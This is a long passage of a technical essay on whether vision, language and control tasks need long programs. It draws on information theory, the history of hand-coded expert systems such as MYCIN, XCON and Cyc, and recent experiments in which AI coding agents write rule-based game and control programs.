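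According to Finzi and colleagues, L is often no more than a few thousand bits, or a few hundred characters, while the most advanced AI models contain terabytes. So if we fixed a million photographs and the labels people give them, and put no limit on a program's running time, nobody could prove that the shortest program that maps the photographs to the labels is longer than a paragraph or so. This would be true even if the program's actual length were millions of bits.

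The limit also applies to Legg's predictors. A proof that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n would also prove that the predictor has a complexity of about n or more. Chaitin's theorem rules out such a proof for large n, even though predictors with this ability exist.

We can have excellent reasons to believe what we can't prove. If someone flips a fair coin a million times and records the results, no one will ever prove that this particular record is complex, but knowing how it arose makes us almost certain that it is. The argument that facts about balloons and clowns have no short program also relies on how they arose, but it is much less certain because nobody can calculate the probability that such facts follow a hidden pattern.

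Chaitin's theorem doesn't apply directly to the claim about L(e, t), because that claim includes a time limit. With a finite set of test photographs, one could in principle run every program of up to m bits for t steps on each photograph. If none did well enough, that would prove the claim. But there are far too many such programs to try one by one, so a practical proof would need to rule out vast numbers of them at once.

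### Structure for a learner with limited time

Since a proof is out of reach, Finzi and colleagues try to define and estimate how much structure a learner with limited time can find in data, a quantity they call *epiplexity*. They start from the two-part description but allow only programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit. Epiplexity is the length of the program that gives the shortest total description, and the remaining bits measure what still looks random.

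AlphaZero shows why the time limit belongs in the definition. A short program can regenerate its weights by repeating the training from the rules of the game and a short random seed, so the weights have very low Kolmogorov complexity. By this measure AlphaZero learned almost nothing, although its network contains a great deal of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces in different positions. That information is new to an observer who can't repeat the training within the time limit.

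The comparison shows that learned content can be large even when no fact about the outside world went into it. But it doesn't prove that a fast chess program must be as large as AlphaZero's network. A smaller network, or another kind of program, might play as well in the same time. Finzi and colleagues use AlphaZero to argue for their definition but do not report its epiplexity.

A simple rule can also produce data that take a long program to predict, or almost none. Finzi and colleagues tested three eight-bit rules for updating a row of cells. They applied each rule 48 times to random starting rows of 64 cells and trained networks to predict the result. Rule 15 produced simple patterns that the networks soon learned. On rule 30 the networks made no progress, so nearly all the information looked random. On rule 54 they kept improving as they trained and learned a lot of structure. Similarly,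 the laws of physics might be short even if predicting the world quickly takes a long program.

Predicting data can also take more structure than generating them. A mystery writer can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a reader has to infer the murderer from the clues. Finzi and colleagues tested a mathematical version of this by generating sequences from tables of probabilities and hiding parts of the tables from the networks. The networks learned to use the visible parts and to infer the hidden ones from the sequence, which the program that generated the data never did. Vision is similar, since drawing a cat from a description is a different problem from recovering the description from the drawing.

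To estimate epiplexity, Finzi and colleagues train a network and add up how far its error at each step exceeds its final error. If a network reads a billion words and its error averages 0.2 bits per word above its final level, the estimate is 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes. A stricter method, which encodes a second network's training on the first one's outputs, typically gives an estimate several times smaller. Neither method searches all programs, so a high estimate doesn't rule out a much shorter program that no network training would find.

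Finzi and colleagues prove a far weaker lower bound than their measurements suggest. If some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, a standard assumption in modern cryptography, then there are data of n bits whose epiplexity grows at least in proportion to log n. They call this a very modest amount of structure. For a trillion bits, log₂ n is only about 40. The proof shows that such data exist but doesn't give an example.

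The order in which a network reads the data also affects the estimate. In one experiment, networks read records of chess games with either the moves or the final position first. It is simple to work out the final position from the moves, but hard to infer the moves from the final position. With enough computing power, the networks that read the position first extracted more structure. After further training, they solved chess puzzles about as well as the others and were significantly better at judging who was ahead. Both groups read the same games, so the estimate can't be a property of chess alone.

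For text, the estimated structure keeps growing as the dataset grows. Finzi and colleagues start from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to how a network's error falls as it gets larger and sees more data. With unlimited computing power, they find that the structure in a dataset of D words or other units approaches

S = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β)

where β and D₀ are constants from the fitted law. If β is 0.3, ten times as much data contains about five times as much structure. This is what we would expect if larger collections kept revealing rarer facts. It also means that there is no single figure for the structure of "language".

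Finzi and colleagues also apply the formula at a larger scale than their own experiments, with a trillion units of data and about as much computation as it took to train Llama 3 70B, an open language model from Meta. The formula again gives text the most structure and images the least. Video has less than still images of the same resolution, probably because successive frames are so alike. Finzi and colleagues think this helps explain why training on text improves performance on many other tasks, including controlling robots, while training on images usually doesn't.

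These figures come from networks that predict whole images, whereas a recogniser only has to predict labels, so they don't show that a program for seeing can be shorter than one for talking. The estimates also depend heavily on how an image is divided into units. When a preliminary step replaced raw pixels with a learned vocabulary of visual patches, the estimated structure rose significantly, probably because the network could model what the picture showed instead of individual pixels.

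## The record of hand-coded systems

From the 1950s on, programmers tried to write rules by hand for translation, medical diagnosis, common sense, vision and driving. Trained networks have since taken over much of this work. People who doubt that these tasks have short programs often cite this history, but it supports them only if the programmers failed because the programs they needed were too long to write by hand.

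Other causes are possible. People may write and repair rules too slowly to finish even a program of manageable length. Or rules may be a poor format for the task, so that adding more of them stops helping beyond some point.

How performance changes as a program grows can help us tell these causes apart. If the task needs too long a program, each batch of new rules should bring some improvement, and any rival that succeeds should also be long. If rules are too slow to write, a faster author should succeed with the same kind of rules. If the format is wrong, performance should level off as rules are added, and a different kind of program should do better without being longer.

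### MYCIN and the knowledge acquisition bottleneck

MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford began in 1972, advised doctors on antibiotics for severe infections. It was an early expert system, a program built from rules that people wrote down using specialists' knowledge. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, described such programs as taking a "middle road". Programs on the "high road" reasoned from first principles, but in such small steps that they were usually too slow for real problems. Middle-road programs instead stored ready-made rules of thumb, which made them faster but gave people more to write down.

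A typical MYCIN rule stated that particular findings were evidence for an organism and gave the strength of that evidence as a number, called a certainty factor. The program worked backwards from its goal. To find out whether an organism might be causing an infection, it collected the rules that could support that conclusion, then tried to establish their conditions by using further rules or asking the doctor.

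Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested MYCIN on ten difficult cases of meningitis. They gave the same written summaries to five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student. Eight outside experts then judged all the prescriptions without knowing that one of the prescribers was a program. They rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for the five specialists and 30% for the student. Ten cases are too few to show that MYCIN was better than the specialists, but it clearly performed at a similar level.

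The program behind this result was short. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the MYCIN team's book, gives its size as 450 rules and about 1,000 further facts in tables. At two minutes each, a person could read all the rules in 15 hours. So a program can match specialists at a task that takes people years to learn and still be short enough to read.

However, MYCIN's rules could be short because they relied on a doctor. A consultation usually involved 50 or 60 questions, and the doctor had to examine the patient, notice signs such as purple spots on the skin, and report them in terms the program could process. The doctor supplied the vision and most of the language. MYCIN also relied on the doctor for common sense. The AI pioneer John McCarthy once deliberately entered that a sample of amniotic fluid came from a male patient, and the program accepted it. One more rule would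 have caught that mistake, but nobody could have listed every such absurdity in advance.

*Major Lessons from This Work* also describes this kind of program as suited to problems with a fixed list of possible answers (MYCIN had 120 organisms), a bounded vocabulary, and experts who need some time to reach a conclusion. Everyday vision and conversation meet hardly any of these conditions. People recognise a mug at once and can't report the steps, so a programmer has little to write down.

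Even in a narrow subject, the rules were hard to obtain. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* reports that asking the doctors to tell the programmers all they knew was "totally useless". The programmers had to draw the rules out by discussing one difficult patient after another. They also tried to let doctors enter rules themselves, but this largely failed. They considered having a program read journal articles, but concluded that simplifying the articles for it would take as much thought as writing the rules. *Major Lessons from This Work* calls knowledge acquisition the "critical bottleneck" in building expert systems.

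MYCIN reached specialist level despite the bottleneck. The team stopped developing its medical knowledge in 1978, without ever trying it on the wards, but the reasons had little to do with the rules and aren't evidence of how long a diagnostic program has to be. Funding had become hard to get, the doctors on the team were moving on, and few doctors wanted to type answers to 50 questions when they could telephone a specialist.

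The format did have a limit that matters for vision. When two rules supported the same conclusion with certainty factors a and b, MYCIN combined them into

a + b(1 − a)

Twenty weak clues with a factor of 0.2 each combine to give 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 0.99. *Major Lessons from This Work* acknowledges that if many small pieces of evidence apply at once, every hypothesis reaches 0.99 and the program can't tell them apart. The method worked because only a few rules applied to any one question. A program that recognises objects has to weigh thousands of faint clues, so the method would fail however many rules people wrote.

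MYCIN's rules were also harder to understand than they looked. The team had assumed that rules good enough for diagnosis would be good enough for teaching students, but they were not. Many rules went straight from a finding to a conclusion and left out the steps between. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that only the underlying models of disease can justify such rules. Making this knowledge explicit would lengthen the program, but the paper argues that it would also make the system easier to understand and modify.

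### XCON and the cost of upkeep

Digital Equipment Corporation sold computers to order, and nearly every order was different. A typical system had about 90 components, and someone had to work out how they fit together. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, Digital tried and failed to write a conventional program for this job. It then invited John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University to write an AI system, which became XCON. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95–98%. Middlesex University puts the saving at $25 million a year, while an account from the University of Auckland puts it at about $40 million.

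The individual rules were simple. The University of Auckland account translates one that helps decide whether a disc drive can go into a particular cabinet, and remarks on the "mind-numbing triviality" of such decisions. But Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year. That is roughly 12 rules every working day. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, so Digital developed a new rule language called RIME and began rewriting XCON in it.

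At two minutes per rule, a person could read all 6,200 of XCON's rules in about five weeks, and could then keep up with the changes in two or three weeks a year. Digital's difficulty is therefore better explained by how slow the rules were to write and repair than by the length of the program. New products presumably caused many of the changes, and a new cabinet's dimensions can't be inferred from those of the previous year's. A trained network would have had to learn the same new facts. If coding agents can make such repairs quickly, this obstacle will shrink.

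The rule format made repairs harder than necessary. In a simple rule-based system, any rule can act whenever its conditions hold, so a new rule may interfere with an old one that the programmer adding it has never read. XCON's programmers kept groups of rules apart by including a condition that named the current step, such as mounting parts in containers. This made the program somewhat modular, but only as long as every programmer followed the convention. A better rule language could make such a program easier to maintain without making the task any simpler.

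### Cyc and common sense

A program that configures computers can ignore almost everything else in the world. In 1984 the AI researcher Douglas Lenat began Cyc, an attempt to write down the everyday knowledge that such narrow programs lack. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives the examples that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Books rarely state such things because every reader knows them. Lenat planned to have people write roughly a million of these assertions by hand. He expected Cyc to know enough after that to learn the rest mostly by reading, starting in the mid-1990s.

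One of Lenat's test cases was Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen. Lenat thought that choosing the right meaning of "pen" went from impossible to trivial once a program had a few facts about boxes and pens. Cyc was in effect an attempt to write the part of Bar-Hillel's universal encyclopedia that ordinary encyclopedias leave out.

By 1995 Cyc had taken a hundred person-years of work and contained about a million hand-written assertions about 100,000 concepts. Lenat called the exact number of assertions a red herring, because good organisation can reduce it. For example, Cyc covered about a thousand occupations, and writing a separate rule for each pair, such as "surgeons are rarely masons", would have added another million rules. Cyc instead used one general assertion, that two occupations are more or less unrelated unless one is a kind of the other, and about a thousand rules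 such as "surgeons are doctors". This is much shorter, but the thousand rules don't follow from one another.

Cyc's developers had to repair the format repeatedly. Most assertions had exceptions; for example, you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, except during heart surgery. The developers therefore attached each assertion to one or more contexts with their own assumptions. They largely gave up certainty factors, because dozens of people were inventing the numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules and couldn't keep them consistent. They also accepted that Cyc would miss some conclusions that followed from its assertions, so that it could have a more expressive language and answer faster. Cyc eventually had over 1,100 specialised reasoning modules, and its developers switched off the most general one because the system ran faster without it. Besides storing facts, Cyc evidently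 had to find the relevant ones and combine them in a reasonable time.

MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Lenat considered Cyc ready for work after 31 years. In *Cyc* (2025), a history of the project, Yuxi Liu counts 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million spent, and concludes that there is still no evidence of general intelligence.

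Based on these totals and a person-year of 2,000 hours, Cyc's first million assertions took an average of 12 minutes each, and the full 30 million took an average of eight. If Cyc had begun to learn by reading, as Lenat predicted, the human time per assertion should have fallen almost to nothing. The comparison is rough, because later assertions may have been simpler or come from existing databases.

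Cyc also became too long to read. At ten seconds per assertion, one person would need more than forty working years to read all 30 million, and by 2001 Lenat thought Cyc would need about 100 million to know as much as a typical person. So even if he had succeeded, Cyc would have supported the view that common sense has no readable program, although people might have understood the parts they needed.

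Cyc has no published record on public benchmarks, so outsiders can't tell how much each cause contributed. They would want to know how well it performed at one million, ten million and 30 million assertions. If its performance was still improving, it may have needed more assertions, but if it had levelled off, the format was probably at fault.

The success of language models doesn't settle the matter either. Training gives them billions of weights, a fast way to fill them, and a different format from Cyc's logic, all at once, so we would expect them to succeed whichever of these Cyc lacked. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) describes the kind of resource Lenat had in mind as a long-standing goal that persists in AI, although other methods have since made great progress on many of the uses he planned.

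### Grammars and translation

Language has the longest history of attempts to use hand-written rules. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated about sixty Russian sentences into English with a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Later systems, such as the commercial translator SYSTRAN, had large dictionaries and many rules for particular words. Google used SYSTRAN for most languages until 2007, when it switched to its own statistical system, which learned from existing translations. In 2016 Google replaced that system with a neural network. Wu and colleagues at Google reported that, on simple isolated sentences, the network made 60% fewer errors on average than the statistical system.

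Hand-written translation rules worked well on narrow subjects. The Canadian program Météo translated public weather forecasts between English and French for more than twenty years from the late 1970s. Forecasts use a small vocabulary and a few sentence patterns, and a word like "front" has only one likely meaning in them. The same method did much worse on newspapers, because covering more topics required more rules. This fits the view that unrestricted language needs a long program, but the difficulty could equally have been that people were slow to write the rules and dictionary entries by hand.

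Hand-written grammars suggest that most of the length comes from vocabulary rather than syntax. The English Resource Grammar, which Dan Flickinger and others have developed since the 1990s, can analyse most sentences in ordinary edited text. It has a few hundred grammar rules but tens of thousands of dictionary entries. This agrees with Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate that syntax takes up very little space compared with words. The rules of sentence structure may well be short enough to read, and people have written them, although it took decades.

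These rules can't choose between the analyses they allow. In "I saw the man with the telescope", either person may have the telescope, and a long sentence can have thousands of grammatical readings. The grammar's developers therefore added a statistical model, trained on sentences for which people had picked the right reading. Such choices depend on many slight preferences, which people find hard to state as rules but a trained model can store as numbers. This part of the failure therefore seems to come from the rule format, though the preferences still add to the program's length when stored as numbers.

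### Hand-designed features in vision

For many years, vision researchers wrote programs that turned an image into a list of measurements, called features, and then trained a simple classifier on them. David Lowe's SIFT method was the best-known example. It divides the area around a point in the image into a grid of 16 cells. For each cell, it records how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions, giving 128 numbers in total. Researchers chose this design because the numbers change little when the object moves or the light gets brighter.

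In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in the annual ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per photograph and was wrong only if all of them missed. Their network had 60 million weights and learned its own features from 1.2 million labelled photographs. Its error rate was 15.3%. Programs based on hand-designed features had won the two previous contests with error rates of 28.2% and 25.8%, and the best such program in 2012 had 26.2%, so that approach had almost stopped improving.

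The losing systems were about as long as the network that beat them, or longer. Leading entries of the period described each photograph with about 100,000 numbers. A classifier that gives each of 1,000 categories its own weight for every number then contains about 100 million weights. The network did much better without being a longer program, which is what we would expect if the losing systems used the wrong format. People had picked measurements that threw away useful information or presented it in a way that a simple classifier couldn't use.

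The contest did not test whether anyone can write a vision program by hand, though its result is often taken as proof that nobody can. All the leading entries learned from the photographs, and they differed in how much they learned. The failure of hand-designed features also doesn't show that every vision program must be long, since it is evidence only about the features researchers had thought of by 2012.

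### Driving code

Driving software long combined neural networks with hand-written code. The networks found lanes, vehicles and pedestrians in camera images, and the code decided how the car should respond. Tesla gave a rare figure for the size of such code in the release notes for version 12 of its driver-assistance software, which reached customers in early 2024. According to the notes, a single network trained on millions of video clips now drove the car on city streets, "replacing over 300k lines of explicit C++ code".

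At 200 lines an hour, one person could read 300,000 lines in about nine months, and a team could divide the work. The code was this short only because it relied on networks for vision, as MYCIN relied on a doctor to see the patient.

Tesla's statement shows that the company preferred the network, but not why the code fell short. Hand-written driving rules need many thresholds, such as how far a car should edge into a junction when nobody gives way, and each new threshold can disrupt decisions elsewhere. The company may have needed far more thresholds than 300,000 lines could hold, or its engineers may have been unable to tune them quickly enough. It would help to know whether the old code was still improving as engineers added to it, and whether they could have matched the network with much more labour.

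### NetHack

Hand-written programs, which the organisers called symbolic bots, beat trained agents in the NetHack Challenge of 2021. NetHack is a computer game from 1987 in which the player explores a dungeon that is different in every game, and death is permanent. It has hundreds of kinds of monsters and objects, which interact in thousands of ways. The best symbolic bot, AutoAscend, had a median score about three times that of the best trained agent. No entry came close to finishing the game, although a hand-written bot called BotHack had finished it in 2015.

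Three features make NetHack easier to hand-code, and closer to configuring computers than to making tea in a strange kitchen. The game depends on a large number of separate facts, such as which corpses are poisonous, but players had already collected these in guides and an online encyclopedia, so the bots' programmers could avoid most of the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The game draws its world with letters and symbols, which a program can read without vision. And the range of situations, though huge, is limited by the game's own code.

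The trained agents had different difficulties. Most learned by trial and error, and a game can last tens of thousands of moves before a mistake has its full effect. Training on examples of better play helped only partly. In 2023 Ulyana Piterbarg, Lerrel Pinto and Rob Fergus trained networks on a large record of AutoAscend's games, and the networks still scored well below the bot. A small team had written AutoAscend in a few months, so its behaviour certainly had a fairly short description. The networks failed to recover that description from the moves, even though they had plenty of weights to store it.

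## Programs written by AI coding agents

If hand-written rules failed because people wrote and repaired them too slowly, a faster programmer should succeed with the same kind of rules. Coding agents are much faster than people. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a software product that a team at OpenAI built over five months, with an agent writing every line. The team estimated that writing the code by hand would have taken about ten times as long. OpenAI was assessing its own tool, but even a much smaller saving would matter for rule-based programs, which need constant repair.

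Weng (2026), in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, argues that many rule-based programs were too hard to maintain, rather than too weak. Someone adds a rule for one case, another case breaks, and eventually nobody dares to delete anything. A coding agent can rerun the old tests after each change, study the failures and revise the rules. Weng maintains EnvPool, a software library that runs games and simulated robots for AI research, and wanted lightweight rule-based programs to test it with. The programs did so well that Weng tried to find out how far they could get without a neural network.

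### Breakout, rule by rule

In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and the highest possible score is 864. Weng first asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for a strategy that would solve the game. The result was mediocre, and you can't tell from a low score whether a program misread the screen, pressed the wrong buttons or followed a bad plan. So Weng asked Codex to run a cycle of experiments in which it tested what each action did, wrote code to locate the ball and paddle, wrote rules for moving, played full games, inspected videos of the failures and revised the rules. Codex also had to simplify the code and check that the score hadn't dropped.

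The central rule predicts where the ball will be when it comes down to the paddle's height:

x = reflect(x_ball + v_x × (y_paddle − y_ball) / v_y)

Here v_x and v_y are the ball's speeds across and down the screen, and "reflect" folds the path back wherever it would pass through a side wall. An early program with this rule scored 99 and a revised one 387. By then the paddle was returning the ball reliably, but the ball had settled into a loop that hit no more bricks. Three further changes took the score to the maximum:

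| Problem | Rule that Codex added | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The ball repeats the same path | After 1,024 steps without a point, aim up to 12 pixels off-centre | 387 → 507 |
| The paddle overshoots fast, low balls | Aim only three steps ahead of the ball | 507 → 839 |
| Off-centre aiming misses the last few bricks | After the first wall, reduce the offset as the ball approaches, and correct for a one-step delay in the paddle | 839 → 864 |

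The finished program scored 864 in all three test games. It read the positions from the console's 128 bytes of memory. Codex later replaced that part with code that finds the paddle, ball and bricks by their colours, and the new version also reached 864.

Game-playing programs written by AI can be very short. In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025) had a language model improve Python programs for three Atari games. The best Breakout program had 125 lines and scored 353, between two standard reinforcement learning methods, DQN (302) and PPO (443). A 131-line program won Pong by the maximum 21 points. In Space Invaders, a 146-line program scored 1,200, less than DQN or a human player. A programmer could read any one of these programs in under an hour.

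These line counts leave out OCAtari, which gives the program the position, size and velocity of every object. As with explanations of networks, the total should include the decoder that turns pixels into objects. Weng's colour-based version of Breakout shows that the decoder can be simple when objects such as the paddle and ball always look the same.

Playing an Atari game well can hardly require knowing many independent facts, because most cartridges held 16 kilobytes or less, including all the graphics. A short program that does it is therefore weak evidence that a short program could recognize what is in photographs, which can show any object.

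The finished programs run without GPT-5.4, the language model Codex used in Weng's experiments, so its weights don't count towards their length.

### A robot that plans inside a simulator

Weng's next example was Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints that scores points mainly for moving forward. Codex began with a rhythmic gait, in which each joint follows a wave and the left and right legs move in opposite phase. This scored 2,291 on average. Steering corrections and better-shaped waves raised the score to 3,162, but a broad search for better settings did not reliably improve on that.

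Codex then added a planner. At every step, the controller uses a copy of the physics simulator to test dozens of small corrections to the robot's next few movements, then carries out the first movement of the best plan. The average score rose to about 6,000, in the range of common reinforcement learning results. A similar controller for HalfCheetah, a two-legged simulated runner, averaged 11,837.

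The Ant controller now includes MuJoCo, a physics engine with tens of thousands of lines of code. Nearly half the final score came after Codex added the planner, so the earlier score of 3,162 is a fairer measure of what the rules achieved alone. The planner also used the same simulator that scored it as its model of the world, an advantage a real robot would lack. But unlike an encyclopedia, MuJoCo is long because it applies a few laws of mechanics to many kinds of joint and contact. People wrote its code and can read it.

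VizDoom, a first-person shooting game, was a harder test of vision. Codex wrote a program that uses colour thresholds to pick out enemies, ammunition, walls and doorways, and rules to shoot, collect supplies and explore. The program read health and ammunition directly from the game. It averaged 557 points in ten games of a battle scenario, but Weng gives no trained agent's score for comparison, so it is hard to tell how good this is.

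### Fifty-seven Atari games

To find out whether these were lucky examples, Weng ran the same procedure on 57 Atari games. Codex worked on each game six times without human help, three times with access to the console's memory and three times with only the screen, making 342 runs. Weng compared the results using human-normalised scores:

(program's score − random play) / (human's score − random play)

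A score of 0 means no better than random, and 1 as good as the human tester. After about ten million steps of play, the median score was 0.81 for programs that used the screen and 0.59 for those that used memory. Two versions of PPO reached 0.88 and 0.92. At one million steps the coding agent was well ahead of PPO, although this comparison leaves out the computation the agent used to read logs and write code.

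Picking the best of six runs for each game raises the median to 1.18, but this favours lucky runs. The games also ran without the random repetition of actions that researchers often add to stop programs from memorising a sequence of moves.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross rooms full of traps to reach keys and doors. One program written by Codex scored 400 points by following a fixed route of 86 short action sequences, while human testers score over 4,000. The program hardly responds to what is on the screen, so a small change in timing could ruin the route. It is a short program for one game from one particular start, and its length doesn't show how long a program that could play Montezuma's Revenge in general would have to be. Weng thinks such a program would need search and long-term memory as well as if-then rules.

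### Short controllers for complicated flows

*Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) tested the method on 13 simulated engineering tasks, including reducing the drag on a cylinder and calming waves in a falling film of liquid. Coding agents wrote explicit controllers and were allowed the same number of simulation steps as reinforcement learning. The best of these controllers beat the best trained network on eight tasks, matched it on two and did worse on three. With Codex, the search cost about $12 per task.

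The controller for turbulent flow through a channel shows how little code can be enough. At each point on the channel walls, it measures the flow along the wall (u) and towards or away from it (v), both relative to that wall's average and spread. It then calculates

s = 0.211u − 0.264v

The controller smooths and centres these measurements, then uses them to push or pull fluid through the wall. This reduced drag by nearly 40%, compared with about 30% for the best trained network. When Garnier and colleagues removed the step that makes the measurements relative, the benefit almost disappeared, so the controller responds to local differences in the flow rather than its overall speed.

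Simulating this channel takes a grid of more than 260,000 points, but most of the controller is one line of arithmetic, so a complicated environment doesn't always need a long controller. The argument from independent facts applies only if the right *action* depends on many separate facts. It apparently doesn't in the channel, but it might in a kitchen, where cups, knives and hot pans all need different handling.

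Garnier and colleagues print pseudocode for 12 controllers, each in fewer than 20 lines. The pseudocode for one of them, a controller for the cylinder, is incomplete because it multiplies the measurements by a "learned vector" without giving the vector's numbers. Those numbers would have to count towards the controller's length, and even with the vector, it scored below the best trained network.

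On the same cylinder task, Garnier and colleagues also gave the agents measurements derived from the whole flow, and the best score fell from −0.12 to −0.33. A good short program was still available, since the earlier controller could run without the new measurements. The agents did worse because they had more possibilities to search.

Other groups have had similar results on small control problems. *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Xialiang and colleagues, ICLR, 2026) used a multimodal model to suggest improvements to programs based on images of their behaviour. The resulting programs performed about as well as PPO on two standard tasks. *PolicyEvolve* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) improved programs for multi-player games by making them compete against earlier versions. In its sumo game, the model's instructions specified which number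 stood for the opponent and which for the edge of the ring, so the program did not need to recognise either.

### Failures where a short program exists

Several of these failures can't show that the program must be long, because a person has already written a short one.

*Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making* (Murphy, 2026) describes code world models, which are programs that predict a game's next state from the current state and a move. A language model writes the program from the game's rules and records of play, and revises it until it reproduces the records. A search procedure then uses the program to try out possible moves. Like the Ant planner, this method keeps the program short by doing more computation before each move. The method worked well for board games in which both players see everything, but gin rummy, in which players can't see each other's cards, was "just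 too hard". The rules of gin rummy fit on a page or two and people have programmed the game many times, so the obstacle was finding the program.

For a large collection of text-based games, Murphy used a less ambitious program that only checks whether a proposed move is legal. With this checker, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash made no illegal moves in tests on 145 games. Without it, only 84% of the model's chess moves were legal. The combined player includes all of the model's weights, so the short checker is only a small part of the player's total length.

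Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, tested newer agents on 12 games from an annual programming competition at Tsinghua University. Contestants write programs that play against one another, and the agents had to write programs to beat 1,920 of these from an archive. Claude Opus 5.5 took first place in six games. In the other six, none of the seven models tested wrote a program that beat the best human one.

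The agents generally did worse when the rules were longer. In five of the six games with the shortest rules, at least one agent came first, but this happened in only one of the other six. But the length of a game's rules is a poor guide to the length of a program that plays it well, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. By their measure, the rules of Go are less than half as long as those of any game in the set.

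Yang and colleagues also tested whether more attempts would help by giving one model, GLM-5.3, three times its original budget of matches in four of the games it had not won. Two of its programs did not improve, and the others rose from 26th to 19th place and from 9th to 6th. Contestants had written better programs for these games. In one game where the model had stopped improving, letting it study matches between other players took it to 15th place instead of 26th, but the same change made it do worse in another game.

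Using coding agents doesn't remove every obstacle to writing rules. Weng expects even coding agents to lose control of a growing program unless they regularly simplify it. Weng also suggests that 80 lines which all affect one another can be harder to maintain than 500 lines in well-separated modules.

Agents can do much better when the short program is already well known. In an example from *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025), GPT-5 received 100 numbers, each 100 digits long and labelled according to whether it was prime. It first tried rules about even numbers and digit sums, and eventually arrived at the Miller–Rabin test, a standard method for checking whether a number is prime. This test presumably appeared many times in its training data. If an equally short program for recognising cats exists, it is not in any textbook, so an agent would have to invent it.

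### Photographs and facts

Weng, who is enthusiastic about rule-based programs, "cannot imagine" an agent solving ImageNet in pure Python without a neural network. This is only an expectation, but the evidence so far is consistent with it.

Agents have written good programs for very simple images. In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025), a language model wrote short functions that measure features of an image, and a learning method combined them into a classifier. The best classifiers were about as accurate as neural networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing). One function took 30 lines of Python. But the paper treats these datasets as little more than a basic check, because simple methods that use the raw pixels do nearly as well.

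In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Ok and Lee (2026) had language models write every number in a classifier, with no training. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten categories, networks written by Claude Opus 5.5 were right only 21–28% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Ok and Lee suggest that a weight attached to a single pixel has no meaning that a writer could name.

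The result was different when a pretrained vision network, DINOv2, first turned each photograph into a set of meaningful symbols. Claude looked at five photographs for each symbol, named the objects, and built a table that linked symbols to categories. This table classified 96.1% of the photographs correctly. The program is short if DINOv2 isn't counted as part of it, but DINOv2 does nearly all the visual processing.

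Ok and Lee's models did better with language, at least on narrow tasks. Networks that Claude wrote without any examples sorted news articles into four topics with about 84% accuracy. A network trained from scratch needed thousands of labelled articles to do as well. A few characteristic words often reveal an article's topic, so this task may well have a fairly short program.

Elementary science questions require more separate facts. When Ok and Lee let Claude choose the design, it wrote 4,288 sentences such as "Hollow bones make birds light so they can fly" and a procedure for matching them to multiple-choice questions. In simplified form, the score of an answer is

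score = max over facts of (match with the question × match with the answer)

The first version got 50.8% of the questions right, while guessing would get 25%. After four more rounds of revision, it got 54.4%. A small pretrained language model that was then trained on 3,358 example questions got 82.1%. A person could read all 4,288 sentences in about 12 hours at ten seconds each, but the program also has a vocabulary of 361,150 words.

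Deleting a random fact changed only about one of the 3,530 answers, as we would expect if most facts rarely matter. In 45% of the harder questions, some fact linked the question to the right answer, but a fact supporting a wrong answer matched better. A better way of combining facts might therefore raise the score even without new facts. None of these models reasons through several steps or writes a long answer, so they are far from being able to hold a conversation.

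### An experiment that could move the boundary

Coding agents can now write short programs that rival trained networks when the input consists of a few meaningful quantities, or when simple rules about colour can extract them. They cannot yet do this for ordinary photographs or open conversation. The experiments don't establish whether this is because the programs would be too long, because rules are the wrong format, or because agents don't know what to write. In the CIFAR-10 test, for example, Claude only filled in the weights of fixed networks, so the test didn't show what it could do with weeks to revise code of its own design.

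Agents have made it affordable to test these explanations by measuring a program's performance as its rules accumulate. Outsiders could never do this with Cyc. Claude's first set of science facts cost $29, or less than a cent per fact. At that rate, matching Cyc's final number of facts would cost about $200,000. Researchers could test such a program with questions on every subject when it had 10,000 facts, 100,000, a million and so on.

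For vision, researchers could give agents a large set of labelled photographs and let them revise their code over thousands of rounds, testing it on new photographs as it grew. The program's measured length would have to include every library and table of numbers it uses, preferably after compression. Otherwise an agent could fit ten million numbers to the photographs and present a trained network as a short program.

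A program of a few hundred kilobytes that recognised objects as well as people do would refute the claim that vision needs an unreadably long program. If accuracy instead kept rising slowly with every tenfold increase in length, the claim would look much stronger. If accuracy levelled off early, researchers could check whether the format was the cause by training a network of the same compressed length.

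## How small working models have been made

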